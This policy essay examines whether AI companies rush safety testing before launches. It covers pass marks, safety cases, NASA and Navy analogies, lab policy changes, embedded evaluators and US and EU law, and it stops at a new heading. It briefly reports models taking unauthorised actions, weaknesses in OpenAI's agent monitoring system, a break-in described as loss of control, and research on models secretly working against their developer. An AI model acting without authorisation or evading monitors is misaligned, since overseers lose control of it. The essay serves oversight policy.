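No published study appears to link the time AI developers allowed for testing, across a set of launches, to what went wrong afterwards. Researchers have run race games with volunteers, and journalists and evaluators have reported a few testing times.

Counting serious safety problems would not reliably show whether hurrying makes launches less safe. Suppose 5% of unhurried launches and 15% of hurried ones led to such a problem, as in the corrected drug figures. Researchers would need about 140 launches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hurrying raised the risk by a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%, they would need about 43,000 of each. The leading labs release far too few models for that, and they replace each one too soon for many reports to accumulate.

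A useful dataset would therefore record smaller failures as well as disasters. For each launch, it would need:

- the dates when the testers expected the launch candidate, when they received it and when the company made its release decision
- the tests they planned, the tests they finished and the results of every retest
- the faults that users or outside researchers found later, with their severity and the number of people using the model
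- the reason for any change to the launch date

The last item would help establish cause and effect. A rival's surprise launch could serve the same purpose as Thanksgiving in the drug study, because it may shorten a test without making the model riskier. Researchers would still have to check that companies do not respond to a surprise by releasing their most powerful model, which might be riskier to begin with.

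AI companies could also learn from models they have already launched. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators review drugs from a year-end surge again before allowing them on sale. Similarly, an AI company could store an exact copy of each launch candidate and later give a new team as long to test it as the original plan had allowed. The company could then count the serious faults the first team had missed. For a fair comparison, it would have to do the same for unhurried launches, because a second team will usually find something.

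A randomised experiment would be more convincing still, and AI makes one unusually practical. Researchers could train models with hidden faults, give identical copies to different test teams, and randomly assign each team two or ten days. They would know which models were faulty, so they could count the false passes. If short tests missed the fault 40% of the time and long ones 20%, about 80 tests of each length would be enough to detect the difference. The teams would know that no launch depended on their answer, so the experiment would measure the effect of having less time, but not the effect of a company waiting for a pass.

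## Do a company's own safety rules hold when a launch date is near?

An AI company can adopt a rule against launching a model that has not passed its safety tests. NASA had similar rules before it lost Challenger, but its managers waived them flight after flight. Such a rule protects testing only if someone has the power to stop the launch, knows what evidence should make them stop it, and does not report to the people who want to go ahead. Who can change the rule also matters, because AI companies have changed their rules more often than they are known to have broken them.

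### A pass mark fixed in advance

Suppose a company decides in March that it will not launch a model that gives dangerous help in more than 1% of attempts. In June, the launch candidate does so in 1.4%. Somebody will point out, correctly, that the 1% limit was arbitrary and, perhaps also correctly, that 1.5% would have been just as easy to defend. Without a written limit, there might not even be an argument, because managers would decide a week before the launch that 1.4% seemed low.

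A company can still change a written pass mark, but somebody has to make the change and date it. A stricter company could tighten a standard at any time but apply a looser one only to its next model. Loosening the standard would then not help managers launch the current model.

Fixed criteria cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users did well on the tests OpenAI used to approve launches, because none of them measured flattery. Passing every test should therefore not oblige a company to launch, though failing one should still block the launch.

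In the summer of 2026, after its models had taken unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job, so product managers who wanted their engineers back had a reason to help finish the security work.

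### Making the company argue that a model is safe

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including for internal use.

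The company might claim that nobody can get useful help with a certain attack from a repaired model. Its evidence could be that the model refuses such requests and that a filter blocks any answers that get through. If the evidence about refusals depends on a retest with new questions that the testers have not run, anyone reading the safety case can see that this evidence is missing. The company has to show that the model is safe, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail.

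A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Someone must have the job of looking for such gaps in a safety case, and enough time to do it.

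### An authority with its own money

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, be the only body allowed to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers trying to keep to the launch schedule in October 2002 could not have decided for themselves how seriously to treat the foam.

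NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in 2005. It later moved much of the work into the management of its field centres, which made the authority less separate than the board had wanted.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the fleet retired in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

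One safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. But the objection had reached him at the top of the agency, and he publicly explained why he rejected it. Neither happened before Challenger's launch. Under the new system, the objectors were heard but could not veto the launch, and Griffin, who overruled them, was also responsible for the schedule.

An AI company could give its testers a budget that product managers cannot change, including a fixed share of computing power, and a boss who is not responsible for any launch. OpenAI reportedly handed its Preparedness team's work to other teams. Whether that made its testers less independent depends on who now sets their budgets and priorities.

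The testers also need time for a second round. Suppose a retest takes two weeks and three launches in ten need one. If a company reserves two weeks for a retest every time, and launches early when the model passes the first round, retests delay each launch by an average of 0.6 weeks. Without that reserve, it has to miss its date or rush the retest in three launches out of ten. The testers must control the reserved time, or engineers will use it up whenever training overruns. The company also has to avoid promising customers a date before the first round ends.

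### What the Navy learned from Thresher

The US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing 129 people. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in the sea, though some experts dispute this. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that the shipyard had used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints during its last maintenance period. The yard tested only as many as it could without delaying the vessel. It found 14% of the tested joints substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

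The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to bring them back to the surface if water gets in. It divides power between three groups. A programme manager runs the budget and schedule, a technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office audits the evidence. The manager can choose the cheapest acceptable repair but cannot approve an unacceptable one. The evidence must be a measurement or observation that somebody else can check, so an expert's confidence does not count.

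According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then, it has lost none that were certified under its SUBSAFE programme. Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, was not certified because the Navy had put off some of the work to return it to service sooner. The comparison overstates the programme's effect, since most of the 16 losses happened before 1945, when submarines were cruder. Even so, sixty years without losing a certified submarine is a much better record than NASA's.

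SUBSAFE has not caught everything. In 2021, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, admitted falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. False results from 1985 to 2017 covered at least 240 batches of steel. No hull is known to have failed because of them, but the Navy relied on them for three decades without discovering that they were false. An auditor who only reads a test report will miss a fault that the tester has hidden, so auditors sometimes have to repeat the test.

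AI companies could copy the Navy's division of power fairly easily. Its technical standards are harder to copy, because engineers can measure the strength of a pipe joint much more reliably than a model's tendency to deceive. AI companies can also lose customers to a rival while a model waits for approval, a pressure the Navy does not face when a submarine waits for its certificate.

### The test in India

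Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said he had been told that the board learned of the test from reports that the Bing chatbot was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

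Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, but corrected itself after the article appeared. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, said Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

Both companies had a rule, and Microsoft has admitted acting before it had the approval the rule required. The trials were small, which may explain why nobody at Microsoft thought to ask. Microsoft was preparing to launch the new Bing in February 2023, but nobody has shown that a deadline was why it acted early. The later approval is weak reassurance, because it is harder for a board to withdraw a model already in use than to refuse permission beforehand.

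Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. In her account, Sam Altman told them in late 2022 that it had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that a director learned about the test in India from an employee, not from Altman. Anyone with the power to stop a launch needs to see the approval itself, since a colleague's description of it may be wrong.

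### Anthropic's standard for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) sets out how Anthropic protects models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is partly meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numerical settings that make it work. After the amendment, the standard no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, including employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that handle the weights.

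Anthropic argued that ASL-3 was aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers outside governments, and that it had introduced more than 100 security controls against them. The company was also applying the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. He also pointed out that the exception might cover many employees.

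The new limit may have been sensible, because it is very hard to protect a secret from people who work with it every day. The timing is harder to defend, because if Anthropic had loosened the standard only for models after Claude Opus 4, it would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4, postpone the launch or announce an exception. It is not publicly known whether the launch date prompted the change, but Anthropic published the new text before the launch, so critics could compare the two versions.

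### OpenAI's exception for a reckless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

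OpenAI's argument depends on how much danger one more model adds. If anyone can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. This argument is sound when the two models are equally capable, but weaker when OpenAI's is better, because the rival's release has not given anyone the extra ability.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the change foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure drove OpenAI's decisions. The conditions limit such a race but don't prevent it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60%, still above the rival's, as long as it judged that the overall risk had hardly risen, and it would be making that judgement while losing customers to a competitor.

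OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when executives rely heavily on a similar argument.

### The promise to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of company policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. In the best-known example, Anthropic had promised to pause until it had better safeguards if a model became too dangerous for the ones available.

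Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would consider delaying a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop if competitors are close behind. Instead, it publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

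Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that the science of testing had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. The testing problem is serious, because a rule that depends on a threshold works poorly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

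Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. NASA gradually came to accept burned seals on the space shuttle, which supports his worry. Regular reports can describe a gradual rise in danger, but someone still has to decide when it has gone too far.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The trust could in principle replace a board that tolerated reckless launches, but that would be a slow response to a launch planned for next week. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

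### A veto over training at OpenAI

OpenAI moved toward stricter rules on 28 September 2026, when it published guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, it was already putting them into practice. A team that wants to start or continue a frontier training run writes the safety case. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply.

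Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. This gives them much more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice on releases management may reject. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will spot it and stop the run. If two of them had to agree, the chance would be 50%. The advantage disappears if all three read the same misleading summary, so the dissent report is an important part of the design.

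The reviewers are still OpenAI executives. The heads of research review the training they are responsible for, and the guidelines make them accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. This may encourage them to take the safety case seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down problems if the company judges them by how few incidents they report.

Some of the guidelines don't depend on staff having the courage to pause a run. For example, the affected run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. The 30-minute rule from August, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), left the pause to staff, who took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the run in September. An automatic pause removes the delay if nobody responds, although a person could still acknowledge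 the alert and leave the run going.

The guidelines also cover mistakes discovered later. New evidence that undermines a safety case, such as a previously unknown security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run. Companies should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to write training data or grade another model's answers, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Without such records, a company might repair one model and miss the fault that model had passed on to another.

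The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They could stop a dangerous training run, but they do not give anyone a veto over a launch. OpenAI published them while its most advanced training was suspended, and restarted that training three days later. It is not publicly known whether every restarted run had a completed safety case and a dissent report. There is some evidence that the stricter approach extended beyond training. By November, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that month it said safety cases were among the new processes slowing its releases.

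### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to secure its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

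The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei also proposed new laws. He still called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not say there what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will recover part of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, on top of the dozens who have already moved, and it could not make up for their absence from other work simply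 by working faster in January.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay, or a very similar one. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had held up pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the delay to impress the public after the share sale. It also shows that the company had a commercial reason for some of the work, since the weights are its most valuable property.

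The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the stock was also joining MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The rise therefore isn't evidence that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to find any sign that they reacted badly to it.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic delayed the start of a new project, which is easier than postponing a finished model that customers expect. But Amodei wrote in October that the company had also held back a finished model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, probably giving up a significant part of its lead.

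A late start helps the testers only if Anthropic also postpones the launch. The company has not published a launch date for the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay will lengthen or shorten the testing window.

### What outsiders can check

| Claim | Public evidence | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before approval | Microsoft's corrected statement, made after Kokotajlo spoke out | The safety board's records |
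| Anthropic narrowed its security standard before launching Claude Opus 4 | Dated versions of the policy | Whether the company could have met the old standard in time |
| OpenAI requires a safety case before frontier training continues | Its guidelines and later statements | The finished safety cases, the dissent reports and any vetoes |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Its prospectus and Amodei's essay | The original and actual start dates, and the standard for starting |
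| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Its announcement | Which research jobs used the model during those days |

Changes to written rules are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two versions. Checking almost anything else depends on what the companies choose to disclose. The prospectus is somewhat stronger evidence than a blog post, because false statements to investors can bring legal penalties. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, and nobody outside the company can rule that out.

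Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Dario Amodei acknowledged in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

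Companies could make some of their promises checkable without telling rivals their plans in advance. Before training a model, a company could write down the planned testing window, the pass marks and the time reserved for a retest. It could then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that would change if the document did. After the launch, it would release the document so that anyone could check it against the code. A dishonest company might register several plans and reveal the most flattering one, so it would have to commit to a single plan for each model. The code would prove only what the company had planned, so outsiders would still need somebody inside to confirm when the testers received the model and whether they finished testing it.

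## What can outside testers, laws and agreements between companies change?

A company that publishes its testing plan can still abandon it when a launch runs late. To prevent that, testers need either testing time that the company cannot cut or the power to delay the launch until they finish a full retest. Most of the measures in force by December 2026 let outsiders see more of the testing, but few would have given testers more time.

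### Testing by invitation

The developer decides when an external evaluator gets a model and how long it can keep testing. An evaluator that finds a fault has no general right to see the repaired version. OpenAI sent SecureBio an updated GPT-6.2 Astra to test before the launch, while Apollo appears not to have tested the final version of Claude Opus 4. As far as is known, no outside rule decided either case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer.

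METR and Redwood Research reached the same limit at OpenAI despite having deep access. Each sent a researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the patches when they published a summary in October.

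Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms for their work. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page calls a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions, including rules on conflicts of interest. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1 and checked its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra against it.

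SecureBio also published the timeline of its tests. If every evaluator did this, outsiders could see which launches left time for a retest. But a standard for evaluators does not bind a developer that has not accepted it. If an evaluator turns down a job because it allows too little time, the developer can hire someone else or launch without an outside test.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is also too weak on independence. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with companies using future access to influence evaluators. An evaluator that insists on a two-week retest may worry about not being invited back. His example is an invented company, so he shows that the rules leave room for such influence, not that it has changed a result.

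### What became of the embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recommends that they start long before there is a launch candidate, which would let them look early for problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

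Six days after Amodei's promise, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. They also asked companies to let evaluators disclose the terms of their access.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require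 narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

With that access, METR could probably find out when testers received a model and which tests they dropped. It could then tell the public, which might make managers more reluctant to cut a retest. But there is no public sign that METR can delay a launch. SecureBio has more limited access at Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish.

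Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other significant business.

METR's first big reports from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November, but they were part of a separate project that began before Amodei's promise, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.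 Deep access let METR examine private evidence and publicly question the company's reading of its own rule, but the review came sixteen weeks after the date of those models, too late to delay any decision made that summer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a report about research speed. The same argument would be weaker for a report on testing time, because dates and numbers of test runs would be much less useful to a rival.

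OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
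| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, covering how test results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead, it could be directly relevant to retests.

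The rules about talking to staff could also keep the public from learning of a shortened retest. If an OpenAI tester told Apollo that managers had cut a retest from ten days to two, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. If the tester was not on a list of approved contacts and had approached Apollo first, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff are likely to discuss a slipping schedule.

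Three safety employees fired by OpenAI called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He knew how such work goes, but he had a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

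### Does European law set a testing period?

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were scheduled to begin a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter covers the most capable models.

The code requires developers to give evaluators adequate time for the risk and the method of testing. The often-quoted 20 business days is an example in the code, not a legal minimum. That would be four weeks, compared with the one week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. If regulators treated four weeks as the normal meaning of "adequate", a company that allowed one week would at least have to explain why. It might reply, as OpenAI could have done for GPT-4o, that months of work on earlier checkpoints should count too.

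The code comes closer to requiring a retest when a model changes. A developer has to update its risk report if something, such as further training that changes what the model can do, materially undermines the reasons it gave for considering the model safe enough. If the developer made the change itself, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model. But the developer decides whether a change is material and which tests to repeat. The code also exempts a model that a more capable one will replace within a month, the same exemption OpenAI allows itself.

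Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that outside assessment is compulsory in some situations. There are two exceptions, both of which would suit a company in a hurry. A developer that has signed the code can go without outside assessment if its model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

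The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than any evaluator has. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers might deter a company from hurrying, but the Commission would mostly use them after a launch.

### Publication duties in American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The New York date in the table comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

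| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Testing | Publish a summary of catastrophic risk assessments by launch | Publish a safety framework and information about the model's risks |
| Minimum testing window | None | None |
| Outside evaluation | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Not required |
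| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Staff who report danger | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | The state's general whistleblower law |

Neither law would have given GPT-4o's testers more time. A Californian developer can publish its summary on launch day, however short the tests were. If it materially changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. A company that loosened a pass mark a week before a launch could therefore wait until about three weeks after the launch to tell the public. Still, SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so a company that described a partial retest as a complete one would take a legal risk.

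The whistleblower protection in SB 53 is probably the law's most useful part for testers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A tester who only thinks a retest was too short may not qualify, and a report does not stop the launch while officials look into it.

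Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in early 2026. In a June essay that year, Amodei grouped it with the other two as transparency legislation and wrote that it was time to go further. His description suggests that SB 315 is not a licensing law, but he heads a company that supported the bill, and the description does not show what the law requires on audits or staff protection.

California is also suing OpenAI. Attorney general Rob Bonta accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which might reveal more about testing schedules than any of the reports companies have to publish.

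### A letter, an accord and a proposed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition is good evidence that many employees of these companies see racing as a real pressure, but it did not commit their employers to anything.

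In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as part of meeting its commitments. But a company could keep the promise about evaluators by inviting one to study a narrow question for six weeks, without making any launch depend on the answer.

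Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits to how powerful their models could become, and would not cross a limit until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

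He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the probability rises to one in two. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum. For instance, companies might agree not to go below 3 on a shared set of texts until they had passed a test of their monitoring.

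A limit like this could help testers because the next model would have to wait for a test result instead of a scheduled date. It would also put heavy pressure on the monitoring test, since every company would want to pass it and move on. Perplexity also has weaknesses as a measure. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, UA.News reports. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the companies would also need the "other measurements" he mentioned.

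Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea further on 30 November. Under their plan, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. They did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

Amodei published his own proposals on the same day, and wanted Congress to make them binding. UA.News lists five principles:

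1. Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test and audit models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
3. Embedded assessors would have employee-level access, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
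4. The law would restrict AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
5. The law would deliberately slow the most powerful models, preferably by forbidding companies to train or deploy models above a certain capability without suitable safeguards.

The second principle could give testers power, because a regulator that can ban a release can also refuse to decide until it has seen a complete retest. A law could make each test result valid only for the version tested, and require the company to repeat the planned tests on the repaired model after a failure. Without such a rule, a company might submit passing results from the old version along with one quick retest, and the regulator might accept them.

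Amodei also proposed a grace period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period, about a quarter to a sixth as long. The proposal would give testers more time before a faulty model could influence its successors. As described, however, it would not delay the launch to customers, so testing before launch could still be rushed.

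In June Anthropic proposed an official system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies could not choose lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An evaluator assigned this way could ask for more time without fearing that the developer would hire someone else next time.

None of this is law. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, although the Democrats' victories in the November elections make new bills more likely. The institutions would also take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar OpenAI plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the risks or set up the assessors.

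### Objections to slowing down for tests

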